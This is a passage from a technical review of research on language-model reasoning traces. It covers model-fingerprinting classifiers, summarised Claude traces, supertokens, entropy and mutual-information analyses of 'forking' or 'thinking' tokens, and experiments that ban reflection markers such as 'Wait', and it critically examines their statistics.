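A classifier can also use the operators and phrases to identify which model wrote a trace. It picked the right model out of 12 in 79.9% of cases, compared with 8.3% by chance. Its macro-AUC, the average of how well it separated each model's traces from all the others, was 0.987. The macro-AUC can be near 1 even if the classifier often mixes up two similar models, because it still separates both from the other ten.

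It's unclear how much the operators contribute to this result. The conference abstract of *ReasonOps* attributes it to "operator distributions alone", but the classifier in the full paper uses 117 features for the operators, such as how often each one occurs and which follows which, and 8,000 for the words in the phrases. The paper gives no score for the 117 operator features by themselves. In predicting correctness, the operator labels alone did as well as the combination across benchmarks, but that may not be true of identifying models, where a phrase that one model uses often could be enough to identify it.

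The 8,000 features probably include words from beyond the three-word openings. Each feature represents a single word, and the filters allow only 2,000 different words in the openings, so the classifier must have used later words unless the real number of features is much lower than stated. The software cuts phrases at 80 characters, which would leave room for mathematical or scientific terms.

The classifier's mistakes are the best evidence about training origin. It attributed 41% of the traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to R1-32B, and 29% of R1-32B's traces to the Llama model. These two started from different base models, Llama and Qwen, but both learned to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1. The classifier rarely confused R1-32B with QwQ-32B, although both started from Qwen2.5-32B. This suggests that the traces a model learns from affect its style more than the base model does.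 The different markers that Hwang and colleagues found in s1-32B and s1.1-32B also support this interpretation.

This comparison uses finished models, which also differ in size and in the rest of their training. A stronger test would be to fine-tune several base models on traces from several teachers, in every combination, and check whether the classifier groups the resulting models by teacher or by base model.

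### Were the Claude traces summaries?

The classifier also confused Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with each other in 21–26% of cases. Their training could explain this, but so could the way Anthropic returns their reasoning to developers. *ReasonOps* describes the Claude traces as raw, but Anthropic's documents contradict this to varying degrees.

*Extended thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation, stated in October 2025 that the API returned a summary of the reasoning for Claude 4 models, written by a different model, with more detail in the first few lines. Developers could contact Anthropic for access to the full text. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the Claude model that Feng and colleagues studied, still returned its full reasoning.

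Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that users could see the vast majority of thought processes in full, and that a smaller model summarised only the part of a thought process beyond a certain length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a similar account, except that a second copy of Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries. At the launch of Claude 4, Anthropic said that about 5% of thought processes needed summarising.

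By November 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking* stated that the visible text is never the raw chain of thought and that no setting returns the raw version. The company may have changed its practice, or the earlier documents may describe different products. In either case, without special access, at least the longest Claude traces in the study were probably summaries. One would also expect long traces to contain the most backtracking.

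A summariser would probably remove many hesitations and repeated checks, which would make Claude look more committal than it is. It would also add its own phrases, so the classifier might be recognising the summariser rather than the model. If the same summariser handled both Claude models, they would be harder to tell apart. A predictor could also learn that tidy summaries come from a model that is often right, which would affect the forecasts.

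The fingerprint might also change over time. *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude through its cloud service, AWS, warns that the summariser's instructions may change.

Ten of the 12 models are not Claude, so summaries can't explain most of the findings, including the confusion between the two models that imitated DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the analysis without Claude would show how much the findings depend on its traces. Researchers could measure a summariser's fingerprint directly by summarising traces from several open-weight models and testing whether the classifier could still tell the models apart.

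### Merging phrases into supertokens

Zhao and colleagues wanted to generate traces with less compute. Byte-pair encoding normally merges tokens only within words, so they used a version that also merges across spaces. If "Let", "'s" and " check" often occur in sequence, they can become one token, "Let's check". Zhao and colleagues call such merged phrases supertokens.

They derived a separate set of supertokens for each of three models from that model's own traces. Without restrictions, many of the most frequent merges were ordinary sequences such as "is the" and "of the", so they wrote a filter that allows only four patterns: phrases that start with a capital letter, punctuation followed by a new line, phrases that start with a comma, and single digits after a space. They kept the 250 most frequent merges that passed.

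With 1,000 merges, the filter reduced the potential saving in tokens from about 28% to about 10%, so most of the repetition in the traces was outside the phrases that look like reasoning moves. The remaining merges look like moves partly because the filter favours the starts of sentences and clauses, where discourse markers usually occur. The selection is still consistent, since about 81% of the top 100 phrases reappeared in the top 100 from a separate set of traces.

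Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to write with the supertokens. This shortened traces by 8.1% on average, while fine-tuning on the same data without supertokens barely changed their length.

### Entropy within phrases

Zhao and colleagues argue that stock phrases carry little information, because the rest of a phrase is easy to predict once it has started. They tested this by measuring token entropy in 10,000 traces from QwQ-32B. Entropy averaged 1.27 bits for tokens outside the merged phrases, 1.11 bits for the first token of a phrase, and 1.03 bits for its later tokens.

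For continuing tokens, the reduction depended on the phrase's length. Compared with tokens outside phrases, their entropy was 33% lower in two-token phrases and 79% lower in phrases of 16 or more tokens, but about 5% higher in three-token phrases. If entropy was at least 33% lower at every other length, three-token phrases must contain more than a third of all continuing tokens for the average to be as high as 1.03 bits.

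The model's certainty within a phrase is also not specific to reasoning, because any frequent sequence tends to have predictable continuations, which is part of why it is frequent. Isolating what is specific to reasoning phrases would require comparing them with the merges that the filter removed, such as "of the", rather than with all other tokens.

A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, assigned higher entropy to the same text, but the three kinds of token had the same order by entropy. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a model scoring its own text, although both models belong to the Qwen family.

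### Sequences of moves in correct and incorrect traces

To study the moves in a trace, Zhao and colleagues sorted the 250 supertokens into nine categories by applying keyword rules in a fixed order. For example, the rules label a phrase that starts with "Wait" as backtracking and one that contains "maybe" as hedging. About half of the supertokens (124) fall into a general "reasoning" category, which includes any comma followed by a word if no earlier rule applies.

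They then compared how often one category followed another in correct and incorrect traces. These are some of the largest differences and a few smaller ones:

| Transition | More common in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing → sequencing | Incorrect traces | 3.7 |
| Problem reference → hedging | Incorrect traces | 2.1 |
| Hedging → hedging | Incorrect traces | 1.4 |
| Problem reference → strategy shift | Correct traces | 3.0 |
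| Verification → strategy shift | Correct traces | 2.1 |
| Backtracking → strategy shift | Correct traces | 1.5 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the first group as problematic and the second as productive. But a "strategy shift" is mostly a phrase that starts with "Let's" or "Let me", which might introduce a new plan or just the next calculation. The 3.0 in the table therefore means that phrases like "Let me" follow phrases like "the problem says" three times as often in correct traces.

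The figures also combine benchmarks of very different difficulty, which alone can create such differences. Zhao and colleagues call the patterns correlational and did not test whether they predict correctness on new traces.

### Graphs of many attempts at one problem

Both vocabularies leave out what the sentences are about. Global chain-of-thought graphs keep this content by covering only one model and one problem each. The analyst samples perhaps 1,000 traces and groups sentences that say the same thing in different ways, such as "1 + 2 = 3" and "2 + 1 = 3". Each group becomes a node in the graph, and each trace becomes a path through it.

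These graphs can forecast where a partial trace will end up by finding earlier traces that passed through similar points. On a small set of puzzles, this worked better than comparing the text without grouping it, though none of the methods was very accurate. All the traces come from one model, so the forecast can't rely on differences between models.

A coarser version groups whole stretches of a trace by solution method, using keywords for each method. On a puzzle about converting a number from base 16, many traces went back and forth between two methods, often to check the answer. Switching seems rarer in *ReasonOps*, where 1.6% of backtracking segments changed strategy, but the problems, models and definitions differ, and returning to a second method as a check is not the same as abandoning the first. A model can also change methods without writing "wait", and a vocabulary of sentence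 openings would miss that change.

### Similar phrases and similar computation

The groups from *ReasonOps* and the categories from Zhao and colleagues overlap less than their names suggest. The table applies the keyword rules to openings that the Stanford team gives as typical of its operators:

| Opening | *ReasonOps* | Keyword rules of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, no" | Backtracking | Backtracking |
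| "Let me check" | Initiating | Verification |
| "Let me think" | Initiating | Strategy shift |
| "But the problem" | Qualifying | Problem reference |
| "But let me" | Qualifying | Strategy shift |

Both studies agree on "wait" and find that models reuse a small number of sentence openings. They group these openings differently, so neither set of categories is clearly the natural one. The studies also aren't fully independent, because the 12 models in *ReasonOps* include all three models that Zhao and colleagues used, or close relatives of them.

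The shared phrases are good evidence of shared writing habits. Models could have picked up these habits from similar pretraining text or from each other's traces, as the two models that imitated DeepSeek-R1 did. But the same text can come from different computations, as Levy and colleagues showed with the Catalan numbers. To test for shared computation, researchers would have to look inside the models, for example by checking whether disabling the components that support rechecking has the same effect in each model.

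The supertoken experiment provides some evidence about computation because it changed how the models write. A model normally runs through its network three times to write "Let's check", but only once if the phrase is a single token. If the extra runs were important for solving the problem, removing them should reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested whether accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points in 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It did in three and clearly fell in one, by 3.3 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on MATH-500. The other 11 results were inconclusive. The extra runs don't seem essential, though most of the tests were too imprecise to rule out a small loss. Since the models still wrote the phrases, the experiment doesn't show whether they need to write "Let's check" at all.

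## Entropy and mutual information used to find the tokens that matter

A phrase can be common in reasoning traces without affecting the answer, so some researchers use measures other than frequency to find the tokens that matter. One team used token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Another used mutual information to estimate how much the network's internal state at each token reveals about the correct answer. Both teams identified words such as "wait" and "since" and concluded that these words have a special role in reasoning.

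### Words with high entropy

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B answer AIME problems and calculated the entropy at more than a million positions. Two invented positions show how much entropy can vary. After "4 × 506 = 202", a model might give "4" a probability of 99.9% and some other digit 0.1%. After a blank line, it might give "So" 50%, "Wait" 30% and "Alternatively" 20%. With H = −Σ p log₂ p, the entropies are

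digit: −(0.999 × log₂ 0.999 + 0.001 × log₂ 0.001) = 0.01 bits

opening word: −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 1.49 bits

Most positions, like the digit, have low entropy. In the Qwen3-8B traces, about half had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had entropy above 0.672. If the team used natural logarithms, as is usual in such software, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits, slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss.

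The team then averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times. Connecting words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because" had the highest averages, along with words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose" and "define". Word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas had the lowest. The team calls the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because it sees them as places where the reasoning can branch.

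Entropy describes a position, and "Wait" ranks high because it tends to appear at positions where several sentence openings are likely. The ranking orders words by their average entropy, not by how often they occur at high-entropy positions, so it doesn't show how many of the roughly 200,000 such positions contain words like "Wait".

The team varied the temperature separately for positions above and below the entropy cutoff. Lowering it hurt accuracy more at high-entropy positions, while raising it hurt accuracy more at low-entropy ones, where the output could turn into nonsense. But this pattern would appear even if the high-entropy words had no special role. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "So" in the example from 50% to 66% but barely changes that of the digit, which was already almost certain. Doubling the temperature raises the chance of a wrong digit from 0.1% to 3%,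 which would ruin most long calculations.

The entropy pattern mostly predates reinforcement learning. The team trained the base model Qwen3-14B, then scored the same responses with versions from different stages of training. The base model and the final version shared 87% of the positions in their highest-entropy fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the positions where the model is uncertain were mostly set before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show the same for the model's reasoning. Given the same text, two models could easily both assign high entropy to the start of a sentence, even if they reason differently.

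### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The main experiment used DAPO, a variant of the GRPO method behind R1-Zero. Instead of updating the model on every token, Wang, Yu and colleagues used only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. They compared this with ordinary training on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Average accuracy, all tokens → top 20% | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 | Change in response length |
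|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% → 54.2% | 1.3 points | 0.8 points | +37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% → 64.4% | 5.2 points | 4.8 points | +61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% → 70.7% | 7.7 points | 11.0 points | +24% |

The gains grew with model size. The largest gain, 11 points on AIME 2025, is only about three of the test's 30 problems. Longer responses may have helped, but they can't fully explain the gains, because the 8B model's responses grew by more than the 32B model's and its accuracy hardly changed. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens lowered accuracy substantially.

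These results show that high-entropy tokens are useful to train on, but not that they are decision points in the reasoning. If a model writes a token that had probability p, the update to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.001 for the digit and 0.5 for "So". Uncertain tokens therefore provide most of the training signal, whatever their role in the reasoning, and leaving out the rest loses little. The team suggests that the improvement over ordinary training came from exploration, since the models trained on the top 20% kept a higher average entropy.

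A random fifth of the tokens would have been a useful comparison, and so would the first token of every sentence. If those first tokens worked as well as the tokens chosen by entropy, the entropy measure would mostly be marking where sentences start.

The results are also consistent with low-entropy tokens having a large effect on whether a model gets a problem right. If a trace contains 500 digits, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong digit ruins the answer, 39% of traces will fail, even though no single digit looks like a turning point.

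### Synonyms and real choices

A choice between synonyms can have as much entropy as a choice between strategies. Suppose the model gives "So" 50%, "Thus" 30% and "Hence" 20%. All three words lead to the same next step, but the entropy is 1.49 bits, the same as for three different strategies with those probabilities, because entropy depends only on the probabilities.

Resampling after each candidate word in turn can separate the two cases. These invented results have the same entropy and the same overall accuracy:

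| Candidates (probability) | Right answers after each | Overall | Information about correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" (50%), "Thus" (30%), "Hence" (20%) | 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 0 bits |
| "So" (50%), "Wait" (30%), "Alternatively" (20%) | 60%, 90%, 65% | 70% | 0.07 bits |

The last column shows mutual information, the average of pointwise mutual information over all pairs of values. Here it measures how much knowing the chosen word reduces uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. Without the word, the uncertainty is 0.88 bits in both rows. In the second row, knowing the word reduces it to an average of 0.81 bits.

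The mutual information between a choice of word and the outcome cannot exceed the entropy of the choice, so entropy is an upper limit on how much the choice can matter. The actual amount can be as low as zero. It would be efficient to resample only at high-entropy positions. The samples would have to be large, though, because with 100 continuations per candidate word, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

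### Planning phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find strategic choices more directly. They argue that phrases used for planning, such as "let's try a different approach", should occur in many solutions but only a few times in each. They collected all sequences of three to five words from successful solutions, converted them into embeddings and grouped those with similar meanings. They then kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, and labelled every token in those groups' phrases as planning and all other tokens as execution.

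This method resembles the one in *ReasonOps* and has a similar weakness. The published steps check that a phrase occurs in many solutions, but not that it is rare within each one. A stock phrase such as "the value of the" could therefore pass as planning. The team removed a random 30% of the phrases and got similar training curves. This suggests that missing phrases do little harm, but the experiment doesn't test for wrongly included ones.

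Most planning tokens had high entropy, which this study defines as ranking in the top 30% of tokens. But fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The team says many of the others reflect variations in wording or calculation that don't change the overall approach.

The figure is low partly because planning tokens are rare. If they make up under 10% of the top 30% of tokens by entropy, then high-entropy planning tokens are under 3% of the text. These are more than half of all planning tokens, so planning tokens in total are less than 6% of the text. Even if all of them had high entropy, they would make up less than a fifth of the high-entropy group. The list of phrases is also incomplete by design and might miss a single "however" that changes the approach. The true share of decision points could therefore be higher than 10%, but high entropy is clearly a poor way to identify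 planning.

The team also trained models with HICRA, a method that gives planning tokens 20% more credit in better-than-average responses and 20% less blame in worse ones. Compared with GRPO, HICRA raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 24.9% to 31.0% on AIME 2024 and from 83.0% to 89.0% on MATH-500. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the changes ranged from −1.4 to +2.1 points.

Two studies improved training, one by favouring high-entropy tokens and the other by favouring planning tokens. More than 90% of high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens, so better training results can't establish which tokens are the decision points.

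Higher entropy isn't always useful either. When Wang, Xu and colleagues rewarded entropy at every token, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.4% on MATH-500, compared with 77.6% under ordinary GRPO. They recommend tracking semantic entropy instead, their term for the variety of planning phrases. It often rose during training while token entropy fell, which can happen because a model can be nearly certain of each next word and still use many different plans across problems. They interpret the rise as the model discovering new strategies, and explain "aha moments" the same way. But accuracy and response length rose over the same period, and longer responses have room for more kinds of phrase.

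### Peaks in mutual information

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty and doesn't depend on the correct answer. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a measure that does. At each token, they compared the model's last-layer state, a list of thousands of numbers, with the state the model produces when it reads the correct answer. They report that the mutual information between the two is usually low and stable but sometimes spikes, and that the spikes tend to fall on words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which they call thinking tokens.

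Mutual information is very hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It starts with n pairs of observations (x, y). The analyst first calculates how similar every x is to every other x, and every y to every other y, using

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 for identical values and approaches 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as distant. The two tables of similarities, K_X and K_Y, are then combined:

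HSIC = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

Here H subtracts the averages from each table, and tr adds up the products of matching entries. The result is high if observations with similar x values also tend to have similar y values.

With a suitable kernel, HSIC and mutual information are both zero exactly when x and y are independent. Otherwise they are different quantities, since HSIC is not measured in bits and changes with σ. The published values can't come from the formula as printed. Since k is never above 1, HSIC can't be much above 1 for any sizeable sample, but the averages for three of the Qwen-based models are between 3.3 and 4.0. The software presumably applies some normalisation that the paper doesn't describe.

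### What counts as a sample

The method needs n pairs of observations, which the paper's appendix doesn't define. They can't be the 100 problems the team sampled, because each problem has its own curve. This gap is serious because the correct answer never varies within a single problem, so its entropy is zero, and so is its true mutual information with anything else at every token.

A later study provides a clue. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, followed the same implementation and fed HSIC the first 512 numbers of each state. The likeliest explanation is that each of these numbers serves as one observation, so that n = 512. If so, the method measures whether two lists of numbers have a similar pattern. A small example with four numbers and a narrow bandwidth shows the difference:

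| State at a token | State for the answer | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 0.44 |
| 3, 0, 3, 0 | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 0 |

In the first row, numbers that match each other in one list also match in the other. This is a legitimate way to compare two states, but it doesn't show that the state carries information about the answer, meaning that the state differs depending on the answer.

Two details suggest a simpler reason for the peaks. In the conference version of their paper, Qian and colleagues specify that the "correct answer" includes the worked solution as well as the final result. The model also uses the last layer's state to choose its next word. A peak at "So" or "Since" might therefore mean only that the model is about to write a word typical of worked solutions.

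A better test would take the state at a comparable point in many problems, such as the first "Wait", and pair each state with that problem's answer. It would then do the same for other sentence openings. This would require a lot of problems. *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation* (Szabó and Kalinke, 2024) shows that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and that no method can achieve a faster rate, so halving the error takes four times as many problems.

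### The outlier rule and the 512-token limit

To define a peak, Qian and colleagues used a standard rule for outliers. They sorted the values in a trace and found the first and third quartiles, Q₁ and Q₃, which have a quarter and three quarters of the values below them. A peak is any value above

Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

If Q₁ is 0.8 and Q₃ is 1.2, for example, every value above 1.8 is a peak.

| Model | Tokens per trace | Peaks per trace | Share of tokens |
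|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 508 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 490 | 5.4 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 511 | 10.8 | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 512 | 16.6 | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 510 | 18.3 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 511 | 24.5 | 4.8% |

The paper suggests that peaks emerge at key moments, based on their rarity and uneven spacing. But the rates alone don't show that anything unusual happens at the peaks, because the outlier rule used to identify them finds outliers in most kinds of data. It selects 0.35% of values in a normal distribution and 4.8% in an exponential distribution, which is skewed but contains no special events. The observed shares all lie between these figures or equal the higher one.

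Qian and colleagues found that base models also have peaks, but less pronounced ones than reasoning models. They measured how far the average peak lay above the median, in multiples of the interquartile range (Q₃ − Q₁). In the Llama-8B pair, this distance was 3.4 for the base model and 4.5 for the reasoning model. In the Qwen-32B pair, it was 2.55 and 2.60. The Qwen difference is very small, given that the rule for identifying peaks usually puts them at least about 2 interquartile ranges above the median.

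The trace lengths are also suspicious, because the average for the 70B model is exactly 512.00 tokens and the others are close to it. The traces were almost certainly cut off at 512 tokens, although the appendix doesn't mention a limit. The models that Wang, Yu and colleagues trained wrote between 2,059 and 3,970 tokens on average for MATH-500 problems. The peaks therefore probably describe only the start of most traces, before the model has done much of the working and often before it has found an answer. This could explain why "Okay" and "First" are among the peak words.

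### Missing base rates

Qian and colleagues chart the 30 most frequent words at the peaks, but don't show how often those words occur elsewhere. The comparison is needed because common words would dominate the chart even if the peaks fell at random.

Suppose 100 traces of 512 tokens contain 2,500 peaks, and "So" makes up 1% of all tokens. If peaks fell at random, about 25 of them would be on "So", so that count would not suggest a link between the two. If 100 peaks were on "So", it would be four times as common at peaks as expected. Other sentence openings would be a fairer comparison than all tokens, as with pointwise mutual information.

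Base rates seem to matter, because several of the frequent peak words are common ones with no obvious link to reflection. They include "To", "the" and "we" for QwQ-32B, and "The" and "and" for the 7B model. Punctuation marks and single characters also occur at peaks, since the team had to remove them from its list of thinking tokens for a later experiment.

The conference version adds results for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. "Let", "So" and "But" were again common at peaks, as were "She", "He", "Perform" and "Admin", which is probably the start of "Administer". "She" and "He" might open sentences about a patient, and "Perform" and "Admin" might open treatment options. This fits the idea that peaks often mark the start of a sentence or option better than the idea that they mark moments of reflection.

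### Why the error bounds don't single out peaks

The paper also offers two theorems that link information to errors. One, a version of a classic result called Fano's inequality, gives a minimum error rate. The other gives a maximum:

error rate ≤ ½ × [H(y) − Σ I(y; hⱼ, given all earlier states)]

Here y is the correct answer, and hⱼ is the state at token j. The sum equals the information that all the states together provide about the answer. More information allows a lower error rate, and the paper argues that peaks help by raising the sum.

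The terms in the sum differ from the values on the curves, however. Each term counts only what a state adds to the earlier ones, while the curves treat each state separately. Suppose the answer is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, which is 1 bit, and the trace has just two states:

| What the states contain | First state alone | Second state alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first contains the answer, the second is irrelevant | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
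| Both contain the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each is a random bit, and the answer is "yes" if they differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The bound is the same in all three cases, although they have one, two and zero peaks respectively. A peak can repeat information that earlier states already contained, and states without peaks can together determine the answer.

The maximum also assumes the best possible use of the information. A mathematics question determines its answer, so states that preserve the question contain all the information about the answer. An actual model can still make mistakes, because working out the answer takes computation, but the theorem applied to that model would imply that it never does. Qian and colleagues limit the theorems to traces of a fixed length and note that longer traces can't add unlimited information.

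### Recalibrating the estimate

Yauw and colleagues tested how much the peaks depend on the bandwidth σ. The similarities carry little information if σ is so wide that all values look alike or so narrow that they all look different. Qian and colleagues had searched for a bandwidth between 50 and 400 without saying how they chose the best one. Yauw and colleagues used 50 for two Qwen-based models and a separate value for each problem with a Llama-based model.

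They then varied the bandwidth for the 7B model while keeping the traces and internal states the same. The table shows the share of problems with at least one peak:

| Task | σ = 10 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 | σ = 100 | σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52% | 52% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 94% |
| Code | 89.5% | 91% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Logic | 41.5% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 60.5% |
| Common sense | 46.5% | 9.5% | 4% | 22% | 88% |

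On logic problems, the peaks disappear and return as the bandwidth changes, although the model's reasoning does not. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since the paper's main results give 79.5% for code at σ = 50 instead of 94%, but the effect of bandwidth is much larger than this discrepancy.

The most common tokens at the peaks also change with the estimator's bandwidth. They are mainly punctuation at narrow bandwidths. At wide bandwidths, words such as "So", "The" and "I" dominate in logic and common sense and appear alongside punctuation in code. The main text reports the same shift for mathematics, but the appendix lists only punctuation, spaces and digits among the top three tokens for mathematics at every bandwidth. The finding that peaks fall on thinking words therefore depends partly on the estimator, and for this model it seems weakest in mathematics, where Qian and colleagues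 first reported it.

Peaks also vary between attempts at the same problem. Yauw and colleagues sampled three traces per mathematics problem and divided the number of peak tokens found in all three by the number found in any. The average ratio was 0.28 for the 14B model, 0.23 for the 7B model and 0.09 for the Llama model. The token that recurred most often was the usual first token of the trace, such as "Okay" for the 14B model. Different traces naturally contain different words, but such low overlap gives little evidence of a stable set of crucial tokens.

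Their published counts also make it possible to check whether problems with peaks are solved more reliably:

| Model | Right in all three attempts, with peaks | Right in all three attempts, without peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 101 of 128 (79%) | 58 of 72 (81%) |
| Qwen-14B | 89 of 94 (95%) | 99 of 106 (93%) |

Peaks made almost no difference, and the models didn't need detectable peaks to answer correctly. However, these were fairly easy grade-school problems, and peaks might matter more on harder ones.

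Yauw and colleagues argue that the number of peaks separates genuine reasoning from lucky guesses. They call a problem "genuine" if all three answers are right and the traces share a peak token, and "lucky" if some answers are right but the traces share no peak token. The comparison is partly circular because these labels themselves depend on peaks. For example, all 99 problems that the 14B model solved three times without peaks count as lucky. The main text reports that genuine problems have fewer peaks, but the appendix implies the opposite, because it gives the same negative sign to a comparison in which the lucky problems have no peaks.

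Yauw and colleagues identified tokens for which the network's prediction settled only in roughly the last 15% of its layers. On average, 82% of peaks fell on such tokens. The association is modest, because these tokens make up 46–76% of the text, depending on the model and task.

Qian and colleagues also intervened on the words they had found at peaks. Running one layer twice whenever the Llama-8B model wrote such a word raised its AIME 2024 accuracy by 20% relative to its baseline, a gain of at most five of the 30 problems. Banning the words lowered accuracy more than banning the same number of randomly chosen words. But both experiments select tokens by word, whether or not a peak occurs there, so they could show that the words matter even if the peaks are an artefact of the estimator.

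## Blocking and inserting markers to test whether they matter

If a model needs words such as "Wait" to reason well, banning them should lower its accuracy. Researchers tried this several times in 2025 and got conflicting results. Qian and colleagues banned the words they had found at peaks in mutual information, and accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues banned reflection markers with a method called NoWait and got shorter traces with about the same accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that a model could do without such words. Other researchers did the reverse, forcing a model to write "Wait" when it was about to stop.

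### Three bans

Qian and colleagues banned some of their peak words by setting the words' probability to zero, then increased the number of banned words. For comparison, they banned the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell clearly when they banned peak words and hardly changed when they banned random tokens. They show these results only in a chart and don't state a token limit for the experiment.

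The paper's cleaned list of peak words is "So", "Let", "Hmm", "I", "Okay", "First", "Wait", "But", "Now", "Then", "Since", "Therefore", "If", "Maybe" and "To". Most of these introduce a deduction or an assumption rather than a doubt. The paper describes removing punctuation from the list only for a different experiment, so the ban may also have covered some punctuation.

The random control is probably very weak. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, a token drawn at random makes up 1/150,000 of the text on average. A ban on 15 such tokens would take effect about once every 10,000 tokens, while a ban on 15 common sentence openers could take effect hundreds of times. If Qian and colleagues drew their random tokens from the whole vocabulary, the control mainly shows that a ban does no harm when it almost never applies.

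To choose keywords for NoWait, Wang and colleagues ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and picked out frequent words. The final list has 17 keywords, including "wait", "but", "check", "again" and "any". In their evaluation, they allowed 32,768 tokens per response, counted unfinished reasoning as wrong, and averaged results over five runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Length, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
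| QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.7% → 73.3% | 78.0% → 61.3% | −18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% → 72.7% | 74.6% → 60.0% | −15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% → 65.3% | 70.0% → 56.7% | −32% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 39.3% → 30.7% | 44.7% → 33.3% | −38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.7% → 26.7% | 40.0% → 31.3% | −40% |

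The first three models support the main result, since their accuracy rose or fell by less than 4 points. With 30 problems per test, changes of that size could be due to chance. The other five lost accuracy on both tests, by an average of about 6 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AIME 2025.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. They class the first three models as products of reinforcement learning and the other five as distilled, meaning trained to imitate the output of stronger models. In their view, distilled models depend more on the structure of the traces they imitated. But size could also explain the difference, since four of the five distilled models are smaller than any of the first three. And Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2025 without the ban is oddly low, below those of all three smaller Qwen3 models. If that baseline is too low, the ban may have lowered the 32B model's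 score more than the table shows.

Ding and colleagues banned a shorter list of words: "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay". They tested one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on six mathematics benchmarks with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They report that the ban changed average accuracy from 43.9% to 44.0% and made responses 30.6% shorter. These averages don't match the six scores in the same table, which average 41.5% without the ban and 40.9% with it. Accuracy fell on four benchmarks and rose on two. With either set of averages, the ban changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at this limit.

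### Masking, prompting and control words

*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) compared two ways to keep a model from writing markers. One was masking, which bans any token that would complete a listed word. The other was a prompt that told the model to use formal, objective language and avoid the listed words. It tested the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

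They also masked two sets of control words. One was a fixed list of ordinary words such as "large", "total" and "first". The other matched the markers' frequency in each setting. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy with a single attempt per problem:

| Condition | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| Markers masked | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
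| Prompt against markers | 61.6% | 32.7% | 23.3% | 87.7% |
| Random words masked | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
| Frequency-matched words masked | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |

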